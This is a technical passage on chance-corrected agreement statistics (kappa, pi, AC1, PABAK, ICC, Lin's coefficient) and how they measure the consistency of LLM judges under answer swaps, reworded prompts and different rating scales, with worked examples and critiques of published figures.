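The coefficient is 0 when agreement is at the chance level and 1 when it is perfect. For the judge that outputs YES at random, $P_e$ is also 0.905 if it is computed from the judge's own label rates, so the coefficient is 0.

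### Five models of chance

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, calculates chance agreement from the separate label rates in each version of the test. In the example with 200 questions, X wins 62.5% of comparisons in the original order and 52.5% after the swap. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with those rates would agree on X for 0.625 × 0.525 = 32.8% of items and on Y for 0.375 × 0.475 = 17.8%. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.506. Observed agreement is 0.75, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.494. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews the many extensions that followed.

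Scott's pi assumes that both versions have the same label rates and estimates those rates by pooling the verdicts from both. X wins 57.5% of the 400 pooled verdicts, so chance agreement is 0.575² + 0.425² = 0.511. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same pooled rates but adjusts for small samples by excluding pairings of a verdict with itself.

Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative to kappa, which critics had faulted for depending heavily on label rates. Gwet (2002) examines this complaint in *Inter-Rater Reliability*. AC1 assumes that only some verdicts are guesses, and it takes an even split of labels as a sign of more guessing than a lopsided one. For two labels, its chance agreement is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pooled share of one label. The prevalence-and-bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) treats every label as equally likely, so with two labels, chance agreement is one half and the coefficient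 is $2P_o - 1$.

| Coefficient | Model of chance | Chance agreement in the example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Separate label rates for each version | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| Scott's pi | One pooled set of label rates | 0.511 | 0.488 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled rates, adjusted for sample size | 0.510 | 0.490 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Guessing, rarer when labels are lopsided | 0.489 | 0.511 |
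| PABAK | Every label equally likely | 0.500 | 0.500 |

None of these coefficients removes the judge's own noise. In the example, repeats of an identical prompt disagree on 10% of items, which gives a PABAK of 0.80, while the swap gives 0.50. The difference of 0.30 is twice the excess flip rate of 0.15. How much the same excess lowers kappa depends on the label rates. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and label it safe or unsafe. Rewriting the safety policy without changing its content raised the flip rate by up to 9.1 percentage points over the rate for identical prompts. An excess of that size lowers kappa by 0.18 if the judge labels half the records unsafe under both wordings, and by 0.51 if it labels only 10% unsafe.

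### Prevalence and bias

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) showed what separates these coefficients. Call the four cells of the agreement table $a$ (X wins twice), $b$ (X, then Y), $c$ (Y, then X) and $d$ (Y wins twice). Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give the two indices that Byrt and colleagues recommend reporting beside kappa:

$$PI = \frac{a - d}{n}, \qquad BI = \frac{b - c}{n}.$$

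The prevalence index (PI) measures how lopsided the stable verdicts are, and the bias index (BI) measures how lopsided the changed ones are. In the original order, X's share of the verdicts exceeds Y's by $PI + BI$, and after the swap it exceeds Y's by $PI - BI$. Kappa's chance agreement is therefore $(1 + PI^2 - BI^2)/2$. Writing $A$ for PABAK, the other coefficients follow:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - PI^2 + BI^2}{1 - PI^2 + BI^2}, \qquad \pi = \frac{A - PI^2}{1 - PI^2}, \qquad AC1 = \frac{A + PI^2}{1 + PI^2}.$$

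In the example, PI is 0.15 and BI is 0.10. The coefficients are nearly equal because the squares of these values are so small.

In a swap test where X always comes first in the original prompt, $b$ is the number of primacy flips and $c$ is the number of recency flips, so BI is preference fairness with its sign reversed. Kappa rises with $BI^2$. If the 50 changed verdicts in the example had split evenly, kappa would have been 0.488. If all 50 had favoured the first answer, kappa would have been 0.519, although the judge would have been more biased and no more consistent. Scott's pi is 0.488 in both cases.

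The effect is largest for extreme judges.

| Judge | PC | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same answer, X and Y equally often | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the first answer | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The judge that always picks the first answer chooses X on every item in the original order and Y on every item after the swap. Cohen's model treats the rates at which the judge chooses X and Y in each order as fixed when calculating chance agreement. Because the two sets of verdicts share no label, observed agreement, chance agreement and kappa are all 0. A tester who saw only kappa could not tell this judge from one that flips a coin. In the formula, $A$ is −1 and $BI^2$ is 1, so they cancel.

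Some real judges come close to this. Shi and colleagues found a PC of 0.12 and a PF of 0.88 for Llama-4-Scout on DevBench. A judge with those figures and no tie option would have a kappa between 0 and 0.01 if the tester named the answers by their original position. Its pi would be between −0.79 and −0.76, which correctly places it far below a judge that picks at random.

Cohen's kappa was designed for two raters who may have different habits, so it makes sense to use separate label rates for each. In a consistency test, both sets of verdicts come from the same judge, and a difference in label rates between them is one of the faults the test is meant to detect. This favours using Scott's pi or PABAK, or reporting PF beside kappa.

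### The names of the answers in a swap test

Kappa and pi also depend on which answer the tester calls X. Suppose X is always the answer from the stronger of two models. X wins in both orders on 180 of 200 items, and the other 20 verdicts change, ten in each direction. PC and PI are both 0.90. Chance agreement is therefore 0.905, and kappa is about −0.05. Shankar and Bangdiwala include a table with the same proportions, for which PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89.

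Now suppose the tester randomly labels the two answers in each item X and Y. The judge's verdicts have not changed, but about half of the 180 stable wins now belong to X and half to Y, so chance agreement falls to about one half and kappa rises to about 0.80. Entering every item twice, once under each labeling, makes the table symmetrical and kappa exactly $2 \times PC - 1$, or 0.80.

The value of −0.05 therefore mostly reflects the two models being compared. When a developer compares a strong model with a weak one, the choices are easy, which usually makes PC high and may make kappa low. Naming the answers by their place in the original prompt avoids this if the tester shuffled the original order, but it keeps the bias term, because BI then equals −PF on any set of items. Naming them at random removes both terms, leaving PABAK, which the tester can calculate from PC without renaming anything.

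The choice of names also affects comparisons with human votes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) calculates kappa between a judge and human voters over three categories (first system, second system and tie), where "first" means the system on the left in the original comparison. For win rates, it names the systems alphabetically. If it had done the same for kappa, a pair in which nearly everyone preferred one system could have had a kappa near zero despite high agreement.

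*Reliability without Validity* reports an extreme case with RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item has one response marked as better. The standard software for loading it always places the better response in slot A. The correct label is then always A, so observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the judge's share of A verdicts, and kappa is 0 for excellent and poor judges alike. After the researchers randomised the positions, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898 across 21 judges.

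### Yes/no tests and the prevalence paradox

In a yes/no paraphrase test, the labels have a meaning, and renaming them at random would destroy information. If the table with 180, 10, 10 and 0 came from a factuality judge, the judge gave YES under both wordings for 180 items and switched between YES and NO for the other 20, so it never gave the same item NO twice. The kappa of −0.05 is then a reason to suspect that its NO verdicts are worthless, even though it agreed with itself on 90% of items.

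Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) called high agreement with low kappa a paradox. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate it with two tables in which two raters agree on 85 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.70 when the labels are nearly balanced and 0.32 when the raters give one label about 85% to 90% of the time. Feinstein and Cicchetti's second paradox, which comes from the $BI^2$ term, is that kappa can be higher when the two raters use the labels at different rates. In two tables with 60% agreement, kappa is 0.13 where the rates are similar and 0.26 where they differ widely.

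The first paradox also occurs in real data. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders*, which compares two sources of automated medical reminders, reports a kappa of 0.10 and a PABAK of 0.85 for a reminder about anti-platelet drugs, where PI was −0.91. For a reminder about eye exams, where PI was only 0.06, both coefficients were 0.90.

Whether a low kappa is misleading depends on what the rare label is used for. The table below compares three yes/no judges with the same JSS. Each of the first two has a usual verdict on each item and, under each wording, independently gives the opposite verdict 5% of the time. One's usual verdict is YES on half the items, and the other's is YES on 95%. The third is the judge from the start of this section, which ignores the statement.

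| | Usual verdict YES on 50% | Usual verdict YES on 95% | Says YES at random 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (JSS) | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on YES | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on NO | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The first two columns support the critics. The judges depart from their usual verdicts equally often, but kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.45 because the items differ. The last two columns support kappa, which separates a judge that reads the statement from one that does not. PABAK gives these two judges the same score, and AC1 scores the one that ignores the statement slightly higher. Both alternatives avoid the paradox by dropping the correction that made a coefficient attractive for yes/no tests.

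The last two rows follow a suggestion by Cicchetti and Feinstein to report agreement separately for each label. With $a$ now counting items that got YES twice and $d$ items that got NO twice, the formulas are

$$P_{\text{pos}} = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}, \qquad P_{\text{neg}} = \frac{2d}{2d + b + c}.$$

$P_{\text{neg}}$ is the share of all NO verdicts for which the other wording also produced a NO. A developer who uses the judge in the middle column to catch false statements would learn that half of its NO verdicts change when the instruction is reworded. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a case in which eye examiners had 94% agreement on "breeding yes" and only 22% on "breeding no".

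Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another replacement, Bangdiwala's B, which divides the sum of the squared diagonal counts by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals. It is less sensitive to imbalanced labels, but a judge that flips a coin scores 0.25, so 0 is not its chance level. *Concordance between Self-Reports and Medicare Claims among Participants in a National Study* calls PABAK uninformative on its own and recommends always reporting kappa with it. With two labels, PABAK is the agreement rate rescaled.

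Kappa can also overstate consistency. In *The Meaning of Kappa*, Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996) found that naive use of kappa can give far too optimistic an estimate of a single rater's consistency, which is what a paraphrase test measures. She argues that the choice of coefficient must depend on how the observations were made. For a yes/no judge, the safest report gives the four counts of the agreement table, along with kappa and the two label-specific rates calculated from them.

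Because kappa also depends on label rates, a value from one dataset may not apply to another with different rates. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that nonrandom sampling can substantially bias an estimate of agreement. Benchmark designers often sample nonrandomly on purpose. The factuality items in JudgeSense, for example, come from 125 source records that each supply one accurate and one inaccurate statement. Since the judges' labels are also fairly balanced, kappa should be close to $2 \times JSS - 1$, or about 0.91 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a JSS of 0.956. In a deployment where 95% of statements are accurate, the same judge could have a much lower kappa even if its stability on accurate and inaccurate statements were unchanged.

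### Verdicts that never vary

If a judge says YES to all 200 items under both wordings, observed and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. Pi and alpha are also undefined, while AC1 and PABAK are 1. When nearly all verdicts are YES, a single item can change kappa greatly. If the judge says YES twice to 199 items and YES then NO to the remaining one, kappa is 0. If it instead says NO both times to that item, kappa is 1.

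Software may return an error, a 0 or a 1 when the statistic is undefined, and the choice affects averages over judges or tasks. A 0 suggests that the judge did no better than chance, and a 1 suggests that it passed a meaningful test. It is better to leave the value blank and report the label counts, because the items can't show whether the judge can tell the two labels apart.

Filling that gap requires a test in which the verdict should change. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge by two rates: how often its verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and how often it changes after an edit that should. At settings where the first rate was at least 0.90, seven real judges averaged 0.945 on the first rate and 0.319 on the second. The edits altered how far a scientific claim went beyond its evidence.

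Bellibatlu and colleagues check for collapsed labels directly by calculating the entropy of each judge's decisions. Entropy is 0 bits for a judge that always gives one label and 1 bit for an even split between two. The lowest value for any judge on any task was 0.881 bits, roughly that of a 70/30 split, so none of the high JSS scores in their study came from a judge that always gave the same answer.

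### Five correlations that are one number

Testers sometimes report correlations beside kappa, as if each were further evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that for two labels, five common measures always have the same value: Pearson's $r$, Spearman's $\rho$, Kendall's $\tau_b$, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Their paper is about comparing a judge with human labels, but the algebra applies equally to verdicts before and after a change. In terms of the agreement table,

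$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Pearson's $r$ on zeros and ones reduces to this formula. Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ applied to ranks, and converting a two-valued variable to ranks only shifts and stretches it, so the correlation stays the same. Kendall's $\tau_b$ compares pairs of items. The two variables rank $ad$ pairs in the same order and $bc$ pairs in opposite orders, and the correction for tied pairs gives the same denominator.

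Kappa has the same numerator, doubled, over a different denominator:

$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad - bc)}{(a+b)(b+d) + (a+c)(c+d)}.$$

When the label rates match in both versions, $\kappa = \phi$ because the two products in this denominator are equal. Otherwise, $\kappa$ is closer to zero. In the example, $\phi$ is 0.504 and $\kappa$ is 0.494. The whole difference comes from X winning more often when it is first, which PF reports in a more readable form.

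This is compatible with kappa's increase under one-sided flips, because the comparisons are different. That increase occurs at a fixed flip rate and a fixed balance of stable verdicts, and $\phi$ increases by more. Neither coefficient penalizes a consistent lean as heavily as PC and PF together do.

Rao and Callison-Burch also surveyed 24 recent papers on AI judges and found that researchers handled ties, refusals and invalid outputs in different ways and almost never presented this as a deliberate choice. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the full table of counts and only one of the five correlations.

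### Ties, several wordings and longer lists

The equivalence no longer holds when ties are added as a third label, because a tie has no natural numeric code and different codes give different correlations. Kappa and pi can still be computed from a three-by-three table, but their values, like the flip rate, depend on the rule for ties.

The earlier example with ties had 120 pairs with the same winner twice, 20 with a tie twice, 20 full reversals and 40 moves between a win and a tie. Suppose the names X and Y are assigned at random, so that each receives 40% of the verdicts and ties receive 20%. With three categories, agreement is 0.70, chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36, and Scott's pi is 0.53. Dropping every item with a tie in either order leaves 140 items and raises agreement to 0.857 and pi to 0.71. Similarly, Rao and Callison-Burch point out that excluding a judge's "cannot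 assess" answers measures performance only on the items where both sides gave a verdict. Weighted kappa can keep the tied items and give partial credit for smaller disagreements, though it matters more for ordered scores.

For more than two wordings of an instruction, Fleiss' kappa uses the average pairwise agreement as $P_o$ and pools the label rates over all the wordings. With two wordings, it equals Scott's pi. Rao and Callison-Burch show that, for two labels, Krippendorff's alpha exceeds Fleiss' kappa ($\kappa_F$) by $(1 - \kappa_F)/(NR)$, where $N$ is the number of items and $R$ the number of wordings. With 100 items, three wordings and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, the gap is 0.0013, so reporting both adds almost nothing.

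Correcting for chance can also change the earlier conclusion that PC falls as the list grows. The table shows the results of Shi and colleagues rescaled against the PC of a judge that picks positions at random and cannot declare a tie. That judge's PC is 1/2 for two answers and 1/9 for three.

| Judge | PC, two answers | PC, three answers | Corrected, two answers | Corrected, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
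| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Only GPT-3.5-Turbo clearly does worse on the longer list by this measure. GPT-4o does better, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet stays about the same.

### Kappa deflation

*Reliability without Validity* makes the most prominent recent case for chance correction. The paper compares 21 judges with human labels and reports both exact match (plain agreement) and Cohen's kappa for each judge. It calls the difference between the two kappa deflation. On MT-Bench the difference is 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, and the paper concludes that plain agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. It reports that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite the finding as their reason for reporting kappa.

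The arithmetic does not support that explanation. The paper describes the labels on MT-Bench as evenly divided between A, B and tie, with chance agreement near one third. An agreement of 0.85 then gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 1/3}{1 - 1/3} = 0.775.$$

For kappa to fall to 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 0.71. Two raters would reach that level if both gave the same label about 82% of the time and a single other label the rest. When two raters use the labels at the same rates, balanced labels give the lowest possible chance agreement, although the paper states that they raise it.

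The definition of kappa fixes how large the gap should be for a given level of chance:

$$P_o - \kappa = (1 - P_o)\,\frac{P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

The gap equals the disagreement rate when chance agreement is one half, and half the disagreement rate when chance agreement is one third. The table applies this to the average exact match of the 21 judges, assuming balanced labels on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Mean exact match | Chance agreement | Expected gap | Reported gap |
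|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.831 | 1/3 | 8.5 points | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.791 | 1/2 | 20.9 points | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 0.912 | 1/2 | 8.8 points | 10.2 points |

On the two benchmarks without human ties, chance correction accounts for most of the gap. On MT-Bench it accounts for less than a quarter.

The rest of the gap probably arises because the two figures cover different items. The paper's exact match excludes every item that humans labelled a tie. The paper does not state the same exclusion for kappa, and its references to three balanced labels imply that kappa includes those items. If kappa also excluded them, and the remaining human labels split evenly between A and B, chance agreement would be at most one half. An agreement of 0.85 would then give a kappa of at least 0.70, rather than 0.48.

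Keeping the ties gives a kappa of 0.48 if a third of the human labels are ties and the judge matches only 26% of those and 85% of the rest. Its agreement over all items would then be 65%. The numbers in the original MT-Bench study are almost the same. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them, and if chance agreement is one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49.

On MT-Bench, alpha is lower than kappa for all 21 judges, by 0.005 to 0.020, although the paper says the two coincide for two raters. On RewardBench they are identical to three decimal places. With thousands of items, a gap means that the judge and the humans use the labels at different rates. For GPT-4o-mini (kappa 0.396, alpha 0.376), the gap could arise if the judge declared a tie on about one item in ten and humans did so on one in three.

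Most of the reported deflation on MT-Bench therefore seems to reflect how rarely judges declare a tie when humans do. This is a weakness in the judges, but correcting for chance doesn't expose or fix it. If both figures left out the items that humans labelled ties, chance agreement would be about one half and the average gap would be about 17 points.

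## Consistency of numeric scores: correlation, agreement and size of shift

A flip rate ignores how far a score moves, so testers who work with numeric scores often report a correlation instead. Let $x_i$ be the judge's score for text $i$ with the original prompt and $y_i$ its score after the change. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{s_{xy}}{s_x s_y},$$

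where $s_{xy}$ is the covariance and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations. Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ applied to ranks, with tied scores sharing an average rank. Kendall's tau-b compares every pair of texts. If $C$ pairs keep their order after the change, $D$ pairs reverse it, $T_x$ pairs tie only in the original scores and $T_y$ pairs tie only in the changed scores, then

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_y)}}.$$

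Without ties, the share of pairs that reverse is $(1 - \tau_b)/2$.

Suppose a new instruction raises scores of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 by one point each. All three correlations are 1, even though every score changed. Now suppose the scores change from 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7 to 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 8. Four scores are identical and the other two moved by one point, but all three correlations are −0.2. They coincide because only two score values occur, as with the binary labels in the previous section. They are low because the texts' scores barely differ within each set, which leaves little variation to correlate.

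If the judge gave every text an 8, the correlation would be undefined. *The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark that reports its judges' consistency as an average Pearson correlation, leaves out any comparison in which one set of scores is constant. A judge that gave every text the same score under one condition would therefore not lower its average correlation.

### The shift in points

The mean signed shift is the average of $y_i - x_i$, written $\bar d$, and the mean absolute shift is the average of $|y_i - x_i|$. Bland–Altman limits of agreement add the spread of the individual shifts, $s_d$:

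$$\bar d \pm 1.96\, s_d.$$

If the distribution of shifts is roughly bell-shaped, about 95% of them fall between the limits. For the uniform one-point rise, both limits are 1, so a developer could undo the change by subtracting one point from each score. For the six scores of 7 and 8, the mean signed shift is 0, the mean absolute shift is 0.33 and the limits are −1.24 and 1.24.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports both the flip rate and the mean absolute shift. Five judges scored the same responses from 1 to 5 at temperature zero while the researchers changed other parts of the prompt. Listing the rubric's score descriptions from 5 down to 1 changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores on the 2,780 responses in BiGGen Bench, with a mean absolute shift of 0.29 points. Replacing the numerals 1 to 5 with Roman numerals changed 16.5%.

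Dividing the mean absolute shift by the flip rate gives the average size of a change when one occurs. On BiGGen Bench, adding a reference answer worth 5 points changed a similar share of scores for Qwen3-8B (36.5%) and Qwen3-32B (37.6%). The mean absolute shifts were 0.44 and 0.77, so a changed score moved by 1.2 points on average for the smaller model and 2.0 points for the larger one. Some of those changes may be improvements, because a reference answer, unlike a reordered or relabelled rubric, gives the judge new information.

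An absolute shift doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. *Justice or Prejudice?* reports a signed ratio for a test that shows the judge an answer's revision history. With the history, ChatGPT's average score fell from 5.23 to 4.94, or about 5.5%, while GPT-4-Turbo's rose from 8.31 to 8.45, or 1.7%. A signed shift in points is easier to compare across judges, because a ratio makes the same shift look smaller for a judge that gives higher scores. Half a point is 10% of 5 but only 5.6% of 9.

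Scores also need a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt. Let $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ be the judge's average scores for text $i$ over many runs of the original and changed prompts. The expected squared difference between one score from each prompt is $(\mu_i - \nu_i)^2$ plus the variance of each score. For two runs of the same prompt, it is twice that prompt's variance, so subtracting the average of the two prompts' repeat differences leaves $(\mu_i - \nu_i)^2$. If the mean squared difference is 0.50 across wordings and 0.25 across repeats, the wording typically shifts scores by √0.25, or half a point. This is the numeric version of the squared-difference identity for flip rates.

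### Coefficients of agreement

Lin's concordance coefficient lowers the correlation when the two sets of scores differ in level or spread:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + \bar d^2}.$$

The denominator is the mean squared difference expected if the two sets of scores were paired at random. For the uniform rise, each variance is 2.917 (dividing by $n$), so $\rho_c$ is 5.833/6.833 = 0.854.

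Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, is one minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. If the penalty is the squared distance between the scores, weighted kappa equals Lin's coefficient. If the penalty is the absolute distance, weighted kappa for the uniform rise is 0.526 instead of 0.854. Ordinary kappa, which penalizes every change equally, is −0.16. Reports of weighted kappa therefore need to state the weights.

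The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) divides the variation in scores into differences between texts, differences between prompts and a residual. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) sets out its two main forms:

$$ICC(C,1) = \frac{M_T - M_E}{M_T + (k-1)M_E},$$

$$ICC(A,1) = \frac{M_T - M_E}{M_T + (k-1)M_E + k(M_P - M_E)/n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts, $k$ is the number of prompts, and $M_T$, $M_P$ and $M_E$ are the mean squares for texts, prompts and residual. A uniform shift lowers the absolute-agreement form, $ICC(A,1)$, but not the consistency form, $ICC(C,1)$. In older notation these are ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1), respectively. For the uniform rise, $M_T$ is 7, $M_P$ is 3 and $M_E$ is 0, so $ICC(A,1)$ is 7/8 and $ICC(C,1)$ is 1.

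| Measure | Scores 3 to 8 all rise by one | One 8 and one 7 trade places |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman and tau-b | 1 | −0.20 |
| Exact agreement | 0 | 0.67 |
| Mean signed shift | +1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute shift | 1 | 0.33 |
| Lin's coefficient (quadratic weighted kappa) | 0.854 | −0.20 |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | −0.20 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.875 | −0.25 |

Switching from a correlation to an agreement coefficient fixes the problem in the left-hand column of the table but not the one in the right-hand column. Every coefficient in the table compares the size of the changes with the spread of the scores, and the right-hand scores have almost no spread because nearly all of them are 8. Only exact agreement and the shifts in points show that these scores barely changed.

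The same one-point rise also gives a lower coefficient when the texts are more alike. If the original scores were 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8, Lin's coefficient would be 0.571 rather than 0.854. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) applies common guidelines for ICC, under which 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate reliability and 0.75 to 0.90 is good. A judge could move between those bands because the texts changed.

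The consistency form of the ICC changes when the scale is stretched, though not when it is shifted. With two prompts, it equals $2s_{xy}/(s_x^2 + s_y^2)$. If a new wording doubled every score's distance from the average, the ranking would be unchanged and Pearson's $r$ would be 1, but the consistency ICC would be 0.80. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* describes the consistency form as a test of rank order that is insensitive to affine changes, which is not quite right because affine changes include stretching.

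Both forms also have a version for the average of several scores, which is higher. If $a$ is the ICC of a single score, the ICC of an average of $k$ scores is

$$\frac{ka}{1 + (k-1)a}.$$

A single-score ICC of 0.60 becomes 0.75 for an average of two scores. *Metric Match* (2026), which compares a judge with a human rater, uses the average version. A developer who relies on one score per text needs the single-score version. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports single-score ICCs over 50 repeats of 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. By the formula, averaging five runs would raise these to 0.87 and 0.94. Across both judges, 44.7% of the variance in scores came from repeats of the same question rather than from differences between questions.

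### Ranking, pass marks and rewards

The right measure depends on what a developer does with the scores.

| Use of the scores | Change that does harm | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers | Two answers trade places | Kendall's tau-b or Spearman's $\rho$ |
| Applying a pass mark | A score crosses the mark | Pass-mark flip rate, mean signed shift |
| Supplying a training reward | The gaps between answers to the same prompt change | Consistency ICC within each prompt |

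A uniform shift in scores does not change a ranking, and the tester may even expect one. *The Metanym Game* correlates each judge's scores across anchor values of 5, 6, 7 and 8. If moving the anchor is supposed to move every score, a measure that penalizes the shift would count correct behaviour as an error.

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* uses the absolute form of ICC to compare human graders, but the consistency form to compare models with the human consensus, on the grounds that a model only needs to rank and space the students as the humans do, even if its marks are systematically higher or lower. That is enough for a class ranking, or if the teacher corrects the offset first, but not for a fixed pass mark. In the uniform rise, the consistency ICC is 1, yet one more student in six passes at any pass mark from 4 to 9.

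The pass-mark flip rate is the share of texts that pass under one prompt and fail under the other. It depends on how many scores lie close to the mark. In the example with scores of 7 and 8, a pass mark of 8 gives two flips in six, while a pass mark of 7 gives none. The two flips go in opposite directions, so they cancel out in the overall pass rate, which is five in six under both prompts.

When scores are used as training rewards and the training method compares answers to the same prompt, a shift common to all of those answers cancels out, but a correlation over the whole dataset can still be misleading. Suppose two answers to a hard question score 2 and 3, and two answers to an easy question score 8 and 9. Rewording changes the scores to 3 and 2 for the hard question, and 9 and 8 for the easy one. The overall correlation is 0.95 because answers to the easy question still score much higher,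 but the preferred answer to each question has reversed. A training method that uses the reward's absolute level, for example by adding a fixed penalty for length, also needs absolute agreement.

A tester can also set a tolerance and count only the shifts that exceed it. Ludwick and Hsiao do this in SANE. In one of their tests, a neutral passage about a neighbourhood programme gains a sentence that belittles a residents' association without using profanity. The toxicity score should not fall by more than a noise tolerance $\varepsilon$:

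$$s_{\text{aug}} \geq s_{\text{base}} - \varepsilon.$$

The paper gives no value for $\varepsilon$, which determines what the test can detect. If a judge's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.71. A judge that ignores the added insult would then give a lower score about half the time by chance, so a tolerance of zero would flag it in about half the cases. With $\varepsilon$ raised to 1.16, it would pass 95% of the time. For a paraphrase, the matching relation is $|y_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon$, and a tolerance of one point would pass every text in the uniform rise. The mean signed shift over many texts would still reveal that rise, so a tolerance works best alongside that average.

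### The width of the scale

A scale with more points raises the flip rate even when the underlying shift is the same. Suppose a new wording raises a judge's underlying assessment by 5% of the scale's range, and the judge then rounds to a whole number. On a scale of 1 to 5, the shift is 0.2 points, so about 20% of evenly spread scores would change. On a scale of 1 to 10, it is 0.45 points, and about 45% would change. On a scale of 0 to 100, it is 5 points, and every score would change. A pass/fail verdict would flip for only about 5% of texts on any of these scales.

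This accounts for much of the 0.181 loss of agreement that Bellibatlu and colleagues found on the five-point coherence task in JudgeSense. When they grouped scores of 4 and 5 as high and 1 to 3 as low, the loss fell by 59%, to 0.074. The loss on factuality, which has only two labels, was 0.057, so the grouping reduced the coherence loss from about three times the factuality loss to about 1.3 times. The size of the reduction depends on where the scores are split.

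Collapsing a scale can increase the measured effect, because grouping scores removes noise as well as small shifts. Suppose a judge alternates at random between 2 and 3 under one wording and between 4 and 5 under the other. On the five-point scale, scores always differ between wordings, but repeats of the same prompt also differ half the time, so the excess is 0.5. If the collapsed scale puts 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, repeats always agree and the excess rises to 1.

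Weighted kappa uses the full scale but penalizes small changes less than large ones. Over the 25 judges, quadratic weighted kappa between the two wordings had a median of 0.820, against a median exact agreement of 0.760. Bellibatlu and colleagues interpret the gap as the share of disagreement that consists of one-point changes, but it can't be read as a share because kappa corrects for chance and exact agreement does not. If 24% of scores change, a weighted kappa of 0.82 could mean that every change was one point and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.82, or that a sixth of the changes were two points and the standard deviation was 1. Their broader conclusion that most changes are one point still looks right. Even with a standard deviation of 1.2, about 60% of the changes would be one point if none exceeded two.

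### Asking for the score on a different scale

Consistency can also be tested by changing the rating scale. In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, Lee, Hong and Thorne (2025) had five models score 1,000 texts on each of four criteria, such as harmlessness and factuality, using four scales: 1 to 5, 1 to 10, five labels from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and yes or no. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement across five repeats on the same scale and between different scales. Mistral-Instruct, a small open model, was generally more consistent than the better-known GPT-3.5-Turbo.

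A smaller experiment on harmlessness varied the temperature.

| Judge and temperature | Repeats, 1 to 5 | Repeats, 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 against 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 against agree/disagree | Yes/no against 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 1.0 | 0.683 | 0.801 | 0.678 | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Llama-2 7B, 0.1 | 0.951 | 0.997 | 0.688 | 0.254 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.908 | 0.788 |

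The choice of numeric scale affects Llama's scores separately from sampling noise. Lowering the temperature removes nearly all the noise, but agreement between the two scales hardly improves. At a temperature of 1.0, the noise hides this effect, because repeated scores on the 1-to-5 scale agree with each other about as well as scores from the two scales do.

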